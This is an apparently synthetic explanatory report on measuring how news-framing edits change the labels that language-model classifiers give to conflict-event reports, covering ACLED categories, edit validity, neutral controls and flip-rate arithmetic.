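# Framing sensitivity in language-model text classifiers and the measurement of flip rates

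## What a framing test of a text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns one label from a fixed list. An email filter, for example, labels each message as spam or not spam. Other classifiers sort product reviews by whether the customer was pleased, or news reports by the kind of event they describe. In research, the list of labels usually comes with a codebook, a set of written rules for choosing among them. A good classifier returns the label that a careful person would pick by following those rules.

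A framing test checks whether a classifier's label for a text depends on the text's framing, which is how it presents an event. For example, two reporters describing the same event might write that soldiers shot a man, or that soldiers shot a man without provocation. If the codebook concerns only what happened, the framing should not affect the label. The tester makes a small change to a text's framing (a framing edit), runs the classifier on both versions and compares the two labels. The edits are ones a reporter or sub-editor might ordinarily make, rather than wording designed to make the classifier fail.

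### Three kinds of classifier

Early programs for sorting reports of political violence matched the text against large dictionaries of names and verbs, which were expensive to maintain and often inaccurate. Neural networks have largely replaced them, and three kinds are relevant to this report.

A fine-tuned encoder is a network in the style of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Developers first hide words in a very large body of unlabelled text and train the network to predict each hidden word from the words around it. They then train it further on a smaller set of texts that people have labelled for one task. The finished network outputs a probability for each of the task's labels, and the label with the highest probability is its prediction. It cannot write sentences or take instructions.

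Hu, Hosseini and colleagues (2022), in *ConfliBERT*, carried out the first of those steps on 33.7 gigabytes of text about conflict and politics, mostly news, but also United Nations material, government records and Wikipedia articles. They trained a network the size of the standard BERT, with 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Part of the benefit comes from the vocabulary. The original BERT breaks the word "separatists" into four fragments, while the versions of ConfliBERT trained from scratch keep it whole. ConfliBERT needs fine-tuning before it can sort reports into categories. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, fine-tuned it on 81,104 records of African conflict events and named the result AfroConfliBERT.

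A general-purpose model is a generative language model, the kind behind chatbots, which produces text piece by piece. It can classify text when prompted to, without any training on the task. Muki and Owolabi prompted four small models with between three and seven billion parameters: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They chose these models because they are quick and cheap to run. In their basic prompt, they introduce the model as an expert political conflict event analyst, list the categories and ask for one letter and a confidence between 0 and 1. A much larger commercial model might behave differently.

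A third kind of classifier is a generative model fine-tuned on labelled examples, as an encoder would be. Muki and Owolabi fine-tuned a Llama model on the same 81,104 records and called it AfroConfliLLAMA. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. An encoder differs from a prompted model both in its design and in having trained on thousands of correct answers. A fine-tuned Llama has the same design as the prompted models but has trained on labelled examples like the encoder, so including it in the comparison helps to show which difference matters.

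### The codebook and the ACLED categories

The running example is conflict-event coding, which turns news reports about political violence into rows of data that researchers can count. The best-known codebook belongs to the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED). Its researchers read reports in more than 75 languages, write a short note on each event and assign it one of six types.

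| Event type | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Battles | Two organised armed groups use force against each other |
| Violence against civilians | An organised armed group attacks or abducts unarmed people |
| Explosions/Remote violence | One side uses bombs, shells, drones or other destructive weapons that act at a distance |
| Protests | Three or more people demonstrate in public without using violence themselves |
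| Riots | Demonstrators or a mob of three or more turn to violence or destruction |
| Strategic developments | Other events that matter to a conflict, such as peace talks, looting or important arrests |

The category names alone do not settle every case. If an airstrike happens during a ground battle, ACLED records one Battles event and no separate explosion. If soldiers fire on a peaceful march and kill someone, the event stays under Protests, with a sub-type for excessive force. Human coders can consult these rules, and a fine-tuned model learns much of their effect from labelled examples. The prompted models in Muki and Owolabi's test had neither the rules nor the examples. The basic prompt gives six category names without definitions, so what a model classifies as a battle depends on its general training. Some apparent sensitivity to framing may therefore reflect a difference between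 the model's definition of a category and ACLED's.

The boundary between Battles and Violence against civilians matters more than the other boundaries between event types. Both types can describe armed men killing somebody. Muki and Owolabi treat the boundary as a judgement of legitimacy, with battles being lawful fighting between armed groups and violence against civilians being what international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, prohibits. They base this on the principle of distinction, which permits attacks on combatants and forbids attacks on civilians. On that reading, mislabelling Violence against civilians as Battles presents an unlawful killing as lawful, while the opposite error implies that a fighting force committed a crime.

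ACLED warns in its codebook that the category "state forces" does not imply legitimacy, and it decides doubtful cases on a factual question, whether the victim was unarmed and unable to defend themselves or counter-attack. A captured fighter executed by soldiers therefore counts as a victim of violence against civilians, as does an off-duty soldier attacked at home by gunmen. ACLED counts villagers who die in crossfire as fatalities of the battle, whether or not the shooting was lawful. Muki and Owolabi therefore go too far when they write that the two categories map directly onto the legal boundary. But a weaker version of their point holds, because people will read a high count of violence against civilians beside an army's name as an accusation, which they will not do with a high count of battles.

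The facts that decide between the two labels can be slight. In one Cameroonian event in Muki and Owolabi's material, the military ambushed separatists in Konye and injured one, and ACLED coded it as a battle. In another, state security forces killed two separatists in Kumbo, and ACLED coded it as violence against civilians. The abridged descriptions do not explain the difference; presumably the fuller record showed that the two men in Kumbo could not fight back. A short explainer by ACLED (2023) defined violence against civilians as violence that an armed group "deliberately inflicts" on unarmed people. The current codebook's definition does not include "deliberately", which leaves a little less room for words about motive to affect the label.

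### One sentence through the test

Muki and Owolabi illustrate several of their edits with the sentence "An unidentified armed group shot and killed a bike rider." A coder who follows ACLED's rules would record the attackers as an unidentified armed group, see no sign that the rider was armed or fighting, and choose Violence against civilians. Suppose the classifier returns the same label.

The tester now inserts one word: "Unprovoked, an unidentified armed group shot and killed a bike rider." This is a delegitimation edit, an inserted phrase that condemns the actor's conduct. The attackers, the act and the victim are unchanged, and none of ACLED's definitions depends on provocation, so the correct label under the codebook is the same. The tester runs the classifier again, and if the second label differs from the first, the pair counts as a flip.

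Generative models often choose their words partly at random, so the same text can get different labels on two runs, and a tester could mistake the difference for an effect of the edit. Muki and Owolabi removed this randomness by having each model always produce its most probable next piece of text.

The bike rider sentence is a clear illustration but a rather weak test. A word that condemns the attackers should, if anything, push the classifier towards Violence against civilians, and the sentence already has that label. The ambush in Konye is a better test. ACLED lists ambushes of armed militants among its battles, and "Unprovoked, the military ambushed separatists" still describes one, so a classifier that now switches to Violence against civilians has responded to the condemnation. A useful set of test texts has to include reports like this, whose correct label differs from the one the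 framing is expected to favour.

Even there, a single flip proves little, because the report may have been so close to the decision boundary that any edit would have changed its label. So the tester repeats the procedure over many reports and computes the flip rate, the share of pairs whose labels differ. The tester then compares this rate with the rate for neutral controls, which are edits of similar size with no framing content. For the bike rider, Muki and Owolabi's control replaces "a bike rider" with "one bike rider". Classifiers sometimes flip on these edits too, which shows how unstable the labels are under any change of wording. In Muki and Owolabi's pooled results for all six models on Nigerian reports, "unprovoked" changed 21.1% of labels and the neutral edits changed 4.4%. The difference, 16.7 percentage points, is the excess flip rate.

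A framing test compares a classifier's labels with each other, so the tester does not need correct labels, which are expensive. But a classifier that labels every report a battle would also pass, with a flip rate of zero. A low flip rate is therefore good only if the classifier is also accurate, which has to be measured separately.

### Who depends on the labels

Framing sensitivity matters most directly to conflict monitors. ACLED publishes more than 375,000 events a year, lists Reuters, the World Bank and the United Nations among the organisations that trust its data, and describes the data as coded by researchers. GDELT Cloud, a service built on the GDELT Project's stream of news articles, generates conflict events from clusters of stories and sorts them under ACLED's categories. Its operators label the coding a beta and expect its accuracy to improve. If the labels in a system of this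 type depended on how stories were worded, a province whose newspapers reprint army statements would show more battles and fewer attacks on civilians than its neighbour, even if the violence in both was the same. This is a risk to check for, not a finding about GDELT Cloud.

Content moderators face a similar problem with classifiers that flag abusive posts. Muki and Owolabi cite a 2025 paper by Garg and colleagues, *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection*, as evidence that such classifiers rely too much on particular words and too little on context. A classifier like this could flag both an insult and a post that quotes the insult to complain about it, but miss a politely worded threat.

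Framing effects can be harder to notice when researchers use models as annotators. The practice spread after Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported in 2023 that ChatGPT outperformed paid crowd workers on text annotation. Muki and Owolabi put the margin at 25 percentage points on political tasks. Their own recent study used models to help decide which events were clear enough for its framing tests. They scored each event's ambiguity, and 80% of the score came from how much the models disagreed and how confident they were. If loaded wording in the original report had pushed all the models the same way, the event would have looked clear.

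A larger sample does not fix classification errors that depend on wording. Random errors tend to blur a comparison between two groups of texts, and more data helps to reveal the difference. But wording often distinguishes the groups, so errors that depend on it can create a false difference. For example, a researcher might use a model to label articles about the same war from the state press and the opposition press. The researcher may find a large difference in the events reported even if the newspapers differ only in their adjectives, and a larger sample would make that false result look more certain.

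How much framing matters depends on the size of its effect, and that size depends on the measure used. The Nigerian figures include two measures of the effect of a single word, 21.1% and 16.7 points. Both are averages over models that may have behaved quite differently from one another, and neither captures reports where the label stayed the same but the classifier's confidence in it fell. We therefore need to ask how much framing changes the labels and which number should measure that change.

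## Which edits should leave the label unchanged

A flip counts as an error only if the correct label stayed the same. If an editor changes "soldiers fired on a crowd" to "soldiers waved to a crowd", a good classifier changes its answer, and a test that penalised the change would favour classifiers that ignore the text. The tester therefore has to decide, before running the test, how a correct classifier would respond to each edit. For most framing edits, the label must stay the same. If an edit alters a fact that the codebook depends on, the label must change. If an edit only adds weak evidence for a label, the classifier's confidence in that label may rise but should not fall.

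### CheckList and contrast sets

These expectations go back to two methods from 2020, when researchers mostly judged a classifier by its accuracy on a held-out part of its own dataset. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy* as a procedure and software tool for testing language classifiers without examining their internals. They borrowed from metamorphic testing, a technique for checking a program when nobody knows the right output but the programmer knows how two outputs should relate. For example, a flight search should never return more results after the user adds a filter.

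In CheckList's invariance test, the tester makes an edit that should not affect the label, and the classifier fails if its prediction changes. Ribeiro and colleagues used tweets addressed to airlines, where replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" should not change the sentiment. In a directional expectation test, the prediction has to respond in a specified way. When the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet, for example, the classifier fails if the sentiment score rises by more than 0.1. The expected response can also be a particular label. Two duplicate questions about the population of England should be labeled as non-duplicates once the tester changes "England" to "Turkey" in one of them. CheckList also includes minimum functionality tests, which are short sentences with known answers, such as "The food is not poor", which a classifier should not call negative.

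The November 2019 version of Google's commercial sentiment service changed its prediction in 20.8% of the location swaps. Its score became more positive in 34.6% of the cases where testers added a negative phrase. Those figures are out of date, but the test types are still in use, and *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's edits to prompted language models.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, took the opposite approach and asked the experts behind a dataset to make small edits that typically do change the correct label. In one example, an astronaut followed a normal career progression "once she was picked" by NASA. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events and so changes the label, which records that order. Their standard, contrast consistency, requires a classifier to label every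 version in the set correctly. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the edited texts than on the originals, by up to 25% in some cases. Gardner and colleagues warn that a contrast set can reveal a model's faults but cannot show that it has none, because nobody can write out every nearby sentence.

Muki and Owolabi cite contrast sets as a source of "label-preserving edits" for their neutral baseline. This is a misreading, since Gardner and colleagues describe edits that preserve the correct label as almost the methodological opposite of contrast sets. The mistake matters because the West African test includes no edits that should cause flips, so it cannot detect a classifier that ignores small changes.

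### Preserving the label and preserving the meaning

An edit can change what a report means without changing its label. Changing the day of an attack from Monday to Tuesday may make the report false, but ACLED's event types do not depend on the weekday. A codebook uses a small part of what a text conveys, and the rest can change without affecting the label. A framing test therefore needs edits that preserve the label, which is a weaker requirement than preserving the meaning. Checking this requires the codebook, because the same edit may preserve the label under one set of rules and change it under another.

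Delegitimation is a good example. In *The Enemy from Within*, Rivlin-Angert and Mor-Lan (2025) study a related kind of language in Israeli politics. They define political delegitimization discourse as "symbolic attacks on the normative validity of political entities", which roughly means language that denies a party, group or institution its rightful standing. They collected 10,410 Hebrew sentences from parliamentary speeches, Facebook posts and news outlets, marked 1,812 (17.4%) as containing such attacks, and then trained and tested classifiers to find them.

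Suppose a tester changes "The party opposed the budget" to "The party, which has no place in our parliament, opposed the budget." If the classifier sorts sentences by policy area, the label should stay the same. Under Rivlin-Angert and Mor-Lan's codebook, the label should change because the added clause is what the classifier is meant to detect, and a flip rate of zero would mean it missed every such edit. A tester also can't reuse a list of loaded words under a different codebook without checking it. "Unprovoked" condemns one act without questioning the actor's standing, so it might not count as delegitimization in the Israeli data.

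Whether an edit preserves the label also depends on how detailed the labels are. If a tester adds "using excessive force" to a report of police breaking up a march, the event type is still Protests, but the correct ACLED sub-type may change from "protest with intervention" to "excessive force against protesters". The West African study uses only the six event types, so this edit preserves the label there.

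### The eight edits under ACLED's rules

Muki and Owolabi test eight types of edit and give one example of each. The table applies ACLED's rules to those examples.

| Edit type | Example | Do the facts change? | Correct event type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimation | Military forces shot at protesters, plus "in self-defense" | Yes, the protesters now seem to have attacked | Protests, or possibly Riots |
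| Delegitimation | Armed group killed a bike rider, plus "unprovoked" | Hardly; the edit rules out a provocation | Stays |
| Provenance | The same killing, plus "according to state media" | No, only the source changes | Stays |
| Intensity | "killed" becomes "brutally killed" | Slightly, in the manner of killing | Stays |
| Negation | "shot and killed" becomes "shot and did not kill" | Yes, the shooting is no longer fatal | Stays, because the shooting is still an attack |
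| Actor substitution | "the military" becomes "the security forces" | Slightly, the force is less specific | Stays |
| Action substitution | "arrested" becomes "detained" | Hardly | Stays |
| Removal of place names | "Bamunka (Ngo-Ketunjia)" becomes "Location X" | No, but the text loses information | Stays |

Judging by these examples, seven of the eight edits are safe. But Muki and Owolabi used other words under the same headings and applied them to many different reports, and some of those combinations are much less safe.

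In the paper's example, adding "in self-defense" can change which label is correct. ACLED keeps a shooting of peaceful protesters under Protests, but the added phrase implies that the protesters attacked first, which would make the event a riot. A coder could reasonably keep the original label if they distrust the army's account, or change it if they take the sentence at face value, so a flip from Protests to Riots should not count as an error. A flip to Battles still should, because nothing in the sentence suggests that the protesters were an organised armed group.

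The phrase "violating human rights" produced the highest flip rate in the study and is the hardest of the delegitimation edits to score. When it is added to the earlier example of the ambush of separatists in Konye, a careful reader may wonder whether some of the separatists had surrendered, or whether the soldiers also shot bystanders. People do not often use the phrase for an ordinary firefight, so it is weak evidence that the victims could not fight back. If they could not, the label would change. Muki and Owolabi interpret such flips as subjective framing overriding the facts of the event. That interpretation is fair for "without justification", which is pure judgement, but with "violating human rights" the model may have drawn an inference that a person would also draw.

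The one-directional expectation is useful here. Adding "violating human rights" may raise a classifier's confidence in Violence against civilians, and a tester should penalise only a fall. Adding "in self-defense" to a report of a shooting may lower that confidence but should not raise it, since the phrase suggests that the victim was armed. The data format that ACLED (2023) documents also has a separate column for whether an event involved civilian targeting, whatever its type. A tester could ask for that judgement on its own and see whether the phrase affects it without affecting the event type.

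Adding an intensity word can change the correct label when the event is a demonstration. One of the study's intensity markers is "violently". It makes no difference to how ACLED classifies a killing, but adding it to "residents demonstrated in Djoum" turns a protest into a riot, and ACLED has a sub-type called "violent demonstration".

Verb substitutions are worse, because verbs carry most of the facts in a short report. In June 2021 a Nigerian task force killed two kidnappers in Koton-Karfe, and ACLED coded the event as a battle. If "killed" becomes "executed", the kidnappers sound like prisoners, and executing prisoners would count as violence against civilians. A classifier that flips here is probably responding to a real change in meaning. Muki and Owolabi nevertheless count the substitution of "executed" as evidence of classifier fragility in Nigeria. They treat "engaged" the same way,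 although "militants engaged villagers" suggests fighting on both sides and "militants attacked villagers" does not. They write that such changes leave "the core factual sequence of the event" alone, which is true when "detained" replaces "arrested" but doubtful for "executed" and "engaged".

Whether negation should change the label depends on what else the sentence contains. A report that the bike rider was shot but did not die still describes violence against civilians, because the shooting injured an unarmed person. But another report reads, in abridged form, "Military killed three former separatists in Balikumbat". Changing "killed" to "did not kill" leaves no event. An ACLED coder would have nothing to record, but the prompt requires the model to choose one of six letters, so neither a flip nor a stable label means anything.

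Actor swaps raise a similar difficulty. Replacing "military" with "security forces" leaves the label unchanged. Muki and Owolabi also describe replacing "Police" with "Unidentified Armed Group", which leaves the label unchanged in a report of a civilian being fatally shot but changes it in a report of an arrest. An arrest by police is a strategic development, whereas a seizure by an armed group is an abduction, which ACLED lists under Violence against civilians.

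An edit's category does not determine whether the label should stay the same, so the tester has to judge each edited word in the context of its report.

### Making the edits and checking them

This is a problem because testers want hundreds of edited texts, and the easy ways of producing them work by type. The simplest is a template, a sentence with gaps and a list of words for each gap. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", supplied a few options for each gap, and used software to generate every combination. To lengthen the lists, they used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to fill in a missing word. For "I really ___ the flight" it produced "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and a person then sorted the words into positive, negative and neutral. Templates give the tester control over every word, but the sentences are short and alike, while real news reports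 are longer and more varied.

The alternative is to start from real texts and apply a rule, such as inserting a phrase or replacing a verb wherever it occurs. Muki and Owolabi do this, replacing a word only if it appears in the report. Rules produce many pairs quickly but don't take the codebook into account. Gardner and colleagues considered automating their edits but decided that people should write the difficult ones, because a program that could reliably change a text's correct label would already have to be good at the task. They estimate that 1,000 edited examples take about a person-week.

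Language models can also write the edits. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 text edits, most of them fixed rules, alongside rewrites that use a language model to make changes such as paraphrases and shifts in register. The model-written rewrites read more naturally than rule-based edits, but a second run may produce different text, so testers should save and publish the exact wording they used.

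Someone has to check the edits, however they are made. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) asked 20 people to compare original and edited texts from several language tasks. When the edits were ones that should be harmless, such as typos, repeated words and changes of tense, the participants judged that 94% of the texts were understandable and kept their meaning. After automatic deletions, synonym replacements, negations and changes of word order, only 39% still made sense and fitted the original label. Another 12% made sense but needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense. These edits were crude by current standards, and hand-picked phrases should do much better. But negation and word replacement are both on Muki and Owolabi's list, and a tester who skipped the check would have counted many correct answers as failures.

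Moradi and Samwald checked by hand whether deletions, synonyms and negation had changed the label. Three annotators read the edited texts, corrected wrong labels and discarded texts that made no sense until they had 200 usable samples per dataset, which took about a minute per text. Muki and Owolabi report manual spot-checks for linguistic plausibility and for accidental cues that would make a flip trivial. Some odd wording survived these checks of naturalness. "Shot and did not kill a bike rider" is grammatical, but few reporters would write it, and none would write "Location X". Plausibility checks would also miss "executed", which sounds natural but changes the label.

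Tran automates the check with a second language model, which judges whether the edited text in each of 313 pairs keeps the original meaning. Tran also measures how many characters changed, so that edits that barely alter the text don't get a high score. The judge rated the meaning as preserved for every change of layout or punctuation. It often rejected edits that put a persona or an emotional appeal before the text, reasonably treating the message as changed. A meaning judge is therefore a poor filter for framing tests. It would discard many framing edits because they add framing, and it might accept "executed" as a synonym for "killed".

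A better check would have coders who know ACLED's rules label the originals and the edited versions in shuffled order, without knowing which were which. The tester would keep the pairs in which both versions received the same label. Pairs whose correct label changed are worth keeping separately as a small contrast set. A language model could do a first pass, but if loaded wording affects its labels too, it would misclassify some flips as correct, so people should decide the close cases. It also helps to finalize the edits before looking at any predictions. Gardner and colleagues advise against writing edits while watching a model's output, because this biases the test towards that model's peculiarities.

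### Building neutral controls

Neutral controls can show considerable background instability. When Ribeiro and colleagues replaced neutral words with other neutral words, the five sentiment systems they tested changed between 9.4% and 16.2% of their predictions.

Muki and Owolabi build their controls from four families of swaps, and make at most one swap per family in each report:

- reporting verbs, such as "said" to "stated"
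- days of the week, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday"
- time connectives, such as "later" to "afterwards"
- numerals, such as "two" to "three".

Changing the weekday is about as neutral as an edit can be under ACLED's rules. Changing a number is usually neutral too, but changing "two students demonstrated" to "three students demonstrated" meets ACLED's minimum for a protest and so creates an event where there was none. "Stated" can replace "said", but "claimed" would cast doubt on the speaker.

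Some of the controls that Muki and Owolabi print also change the framing. The control for "in self-defense" changes "Military forces shot at protesters" to "Military forces *reported* shooting at protesters", which turns a fact into the army's account. The control for "according to state media" begins "It was stated that", which also attributes the killing to a source, though an unnamed one. This may suit a test of whether state media in particular affects the label, but the comparison removes whatever effect attribution has by itself and so understates how much provenance affects the label.

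A control can also change the text too little. Adding "violating human rights" lengthens a sentence by three words, while changing "Monday" to "Tuesday" adds none. If classifiers are less stable when a text gets longer, part of the difference between the two flip rates comes from length, and the comparison overstates the effect of framing. Matching each control to its edit in length, position and punctuation avoids this problem. For "Unprovoked, an unidentified armed group shot and killed a bike rider", a good control would be "Yesterday, an unidentified armed group shot and killed a bike rider".

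## How a flip rate is computed

A flip rate is the number of flips divided by the number of pairs tested. For N texts, where $x_i$ is an original, $x_i'$ is its edited version and $f$ is the classifier,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq f(x_i')]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match. Two testers can apply this formula to the same classifier and the same edit and still report quite different flip rates, because each has to decide which pairs to count and how to handle missing answers.

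### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels 150 of 200 conflict reports correctly. A tester then inserts a condemning phrase into each report. The phrase doesn't change any report's correct label, but it changes 30 of the classifier's predictions.

| Change in the prediction | Reports |
|---|---|
| Correct to wrong | 18 |
| Wrong to correct | 6 |
| One wrong label to another | 6 |
| All flips | 30 |

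The flip rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%. Accuracy falls 6 points, from 75% (150 reports) to 69% (138 reports). The classifier also mislabels 18 of the 150 reports it originally labeled correctly, or 12%. All three figures are correct, but a vendor would presumably report the 6-point drop because it is the smallest.

### Which pairs to count

The 15% rate is higher than the 12% rate because it includes the 50 reports that the classifier initially got wrong. The labels of 12 of those reports flipped, a rate of 24%. Real classifiers often show this pattern, since they tend to have low confidence on the texts they get wrong, and low-confidence labels flip easily.

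Counting only the originally correct texts ensures that every flip is an error, but it tests each classifier on a different set of texts. A weak classifier is tested only on the easier reports that it labeled correctly, while a strong one is also tested on harder reports. A conflict monitor publishes wrong labels along with right ones, and would want to know how stable all its labels are. For comparing classifiers, the rate over all pairs is the better default, with the breakdown above printed beside it.

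Many edits apply only to some texts. If "killed" appears in 40 of the 200 reports and replacing it flips 10 labels, the flip rate is 25% of the edited reports and 5% of the whole set. The 25% measures how sensitive the classifier is to the word, and the 5% measures how much of the archive would change. Muki and Owolabi divide by the number of edited texts, which can be very small. In Cameroon, substituting the verb "engaged" flipped 50% of labels, or three of six pairs. Those six pairs probably came from one report given to each of the six models, since the counts in their table of words are all multiples of six.

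### Several edits to the same text

When a tester tries several edits on each text, they can either average the edits' flip rates or count a text as unstable if any edit flips it. Suppose five framing edits each flip 5% of texts. The average flip rate is 5%. If the edits act independently, a text keeps its label through all five with probability $0.95^5$, or 77.4%, so 22.6% of texts count as unstable. For $k$ independent edits that each flip a share $p$ of texts, the unstable share is $1-(1-p)^k$.

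Flips are unlikely to be independent, because a report near the decision boundary will flip under many edits. The share of reports that flip at least once ranges from 5%, if the same reports flip every time, to 25%, if no report flips twice. This "any flip" rate depends on how many edits the tester tried, so it can be interpreted only alongside the rate for an equal number of neutral controls.

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, defined two measures of the "any flip" type for individual words. The single-word flip capability of a word $w$, written $\kappa(w)$, is the share of correctly labelled sentences that flip when $w$ replaces one of the existing words in at least one position. The robustness of the classifier, written $\rho$, is one minus the average of $\kappa$ over the whole vocabulary:

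$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w\in V}\kappa(w)$$

where $|V|$ is the number of words in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of just two words, one with a $\kappa$ of 10% and the other of 30%, $\rho$ would be 80%.

Xu and colleagues designed these measures to study deliberate attacks, but a tester could also compute $\kappa$ for a list of framing words. The values would look alarmingly high beside ordinary flip rates. In Xu and colleagues' tests on BERT classifiers, 95% of words had a $\kappa$ of at least 6.5%. The sentences averaged about 30 words, so each new word had about 30 chances per sentence to cause a flip. If the positions were independent, a flip rate of 0.22% per position would be enough to produce a $\kappa$ of about 6.5%. The definition of $\kappa$ also doesn't account for meaning. Replacing "killed" with "photographed" counts as a success if the label changes, although a good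 classifier would change it too.

### Abstentions and unusable answers

Some classifiers can abstain instead of choosing a label, so the tester has to decide whether a change from a label to an abstention counts as a flip. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) shows how much the flip rate depends on this decision. Su and colleagues gave models a claim and several pieces of evidence, with most sources labeled high or low trust. The models had to answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was not enough to decide. The researchers then swapped the trust labels, kept the evidence the same and checked whether the verdicts changed.

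They split the flips into reversals, from "supports" to "refutes" or back, and abstention flips, where one of the two answers is "not enough information". One of their fine-tuned models, with four billion parameters, flipped on 8.9% of pairs in their main test, and 78% of those flips involved an abstention. They then tried a prompt that told the model not to let trust labels decide the verdict and advised it to ask for more evidence when all its sources were of low trust. The overall flip rate rose to 20.0%, even though reversals fell from about 2% of pairs to 1.4%. The other 18.6 points were abstention flips.

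Su and colleagues count an abstention as an error if the system publishes its verdicts directly, but accept that it could be tolerable if the system passes doubtful claims to human checkers. The same reasoning applies to conflict reports. If "unprovoked" makes a classifier send a report to a human coder, the coder spends a few minutes on it. If the word instead switches the label from Battles to Violence against civilians, the changed label goes into the data.

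They also restrict the denominator to pairs where the model's confidence was 0.7 or higher for at least one of its two answers. A confident "supports" often turned into a hesitant "not enough information", and requiring confidence in both answers would have excluded those pairs.

General-purpose models can also give an unusable answer, such as a paragraph of commentary when the prompt asked for one letter. Suppose this happens for 10 of the 200 edited reports, and 30 of the other 190 flip. The flip rate is 15.8% if the tester drops the 10 reports, 20% if the tester counts them as flips, and 15% if the tester counts them as unchanged. A fine-tuned encoder always outputs a label, so this choice changes only the general-purpose model's flip rate and can bias a comparison between the two. It is safest to report the number of unusable answers separately.

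### Flips and accuracy

The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the number of labels that became correct and the number that became wrong. Flips in opposite directions therefore cancel, and flips from one wrong label to another have no effect. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, drew attention to this in compressed language models, which can match the original model's accuracy while answering many questions differently.

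Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) give an extreme case in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. They took models that pick one option from a fixed list and compressed them by storing their parameters less precisely. One compressed version of a 27-billion-parameter model changed 1,000 of the original's 31,275 answers. Of these changes, 436 were from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right and 134 from one wrong answer to another. The net loss was six correct answers, too small to distinguish from no change in accuracy.

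Framing edits can produce a similar gap. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) put a false health claim, with a warning that it was unsupported, in front of 300 questions. They then compared the models' answers with their answers to the plain questions. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers, but Qwen's accuracy fell by 6 points and GPT's by 8. Zhao and Yang conclude that GPT flipped more correct answers, while Qwen more often switched from one wrong answer to another.

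That may be true, but the totals don't show it. About 58 answers flipped for each model. Qwen's net loss of 18 correct answers could mean that it lost 38 and gained 20, with no changes between wrong answers. GPT's net loss of 24 could mean that it lost 24 and gained none, with the other 34 flips between wrong answers. In that case, Qwen would have lost more correct answers than GPT. Zhao and Yang could settle the question by counting each of the three kinds of flip, as in the worked example.

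### Flips between versions of a model

Developers use the same arithmetic when they replace one model with another and compare the two models' labels on unchanged texts. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the number of these cases divided by the total number of texts tested. A positive flip is a mistake that the new model corrects. Developers care about negative flips because users notice when something stops working, even if the new model is better on average.

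In the worked example, the original reports take the place of the old model and the edited reports take the place of the new one. The negative flip rate is 18 out of 200, or 9%, and the positive flip rate is 3%. The difference is the 6-point fall in accuracy. The 12% given earlier divides the same 18 by the 150 correct labels instead of all 200. Papers that report "lost correct labels" do not always make clear which denominator they use.

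A model that makes few errors must have a low negative flip rate, because every negative flip is one of its errors. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate and calls the result the negative flip impact. In the example, the classifier makes 62 errors on the edited reports, and 18 of these are errors it did not make on the originals, so the negative flip impact is 29%.

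An update can also make a model less robust without making it less accurate, and *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends negative flips to such cases. A framing test can apply this idea by counting the reports that kept their label under the old version but flip under the new one. Two versions may both have a flip rate of 15% but flip on different reports, which matters to anyone who had checked the old version's weaknesses by hand.

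### Which label turned into which

For a conflict monitor, the direction of the flips can matter more than their number. Suppose the 30 flips in the worked example break down as follows, with original labels in the rows and labels after the edit in the columns.

| Label before the edit | Battles after | Violence against civilians after | Riots after | Protests after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
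| Battles | 62 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Violence against civilians | 4 | 65 | 1 | 0 | 70 |
| Riots | 0 | 5 | 14 | 1 | 20 |
| Protests | 0 | 0 | 1 | 29 | 30 |
| Total after | 66 | 87 | 17 | 30 | 200 |

The condemning phrase moved 22 reports into Violence against civilians and 5 out of it. The classifier's count of such attacks would therefore rise from 70 to 87, or 24%, although the events are the same. If the 30 flips had been split equally between the two directions, the flip rate would still be 15% but the totals would not have changed.

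The raw counts depend partly on the reports' original labels, since a report already under Violence against civilians cannot move into it. Dividing by the row total corrects for this. Of the 80 reports first labelled as battles, 17 (21%) moved to Violence against civilians, and 4 of the 70 reports first labelled as violence against civilians (6%) moved the other way. The tester should make the same table for the neutral controls, because some classifiers tend to move reports into one particular category after any change of wording. Muki and Owolabi's tables give flip rates by word and by model but not by direction, so they do not show whether "unprovoked" pushed reports towards Violence against civilians, as one would expect, or changed labels in no consistent direction.

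### Flips from rerunning the same text

Some flips would happen even if the tester changed nothing. Muki and Owolabi set the temperature to zero to remove randomness, which should produce the same output for the same input. With commercial services, it often does not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines this problem.

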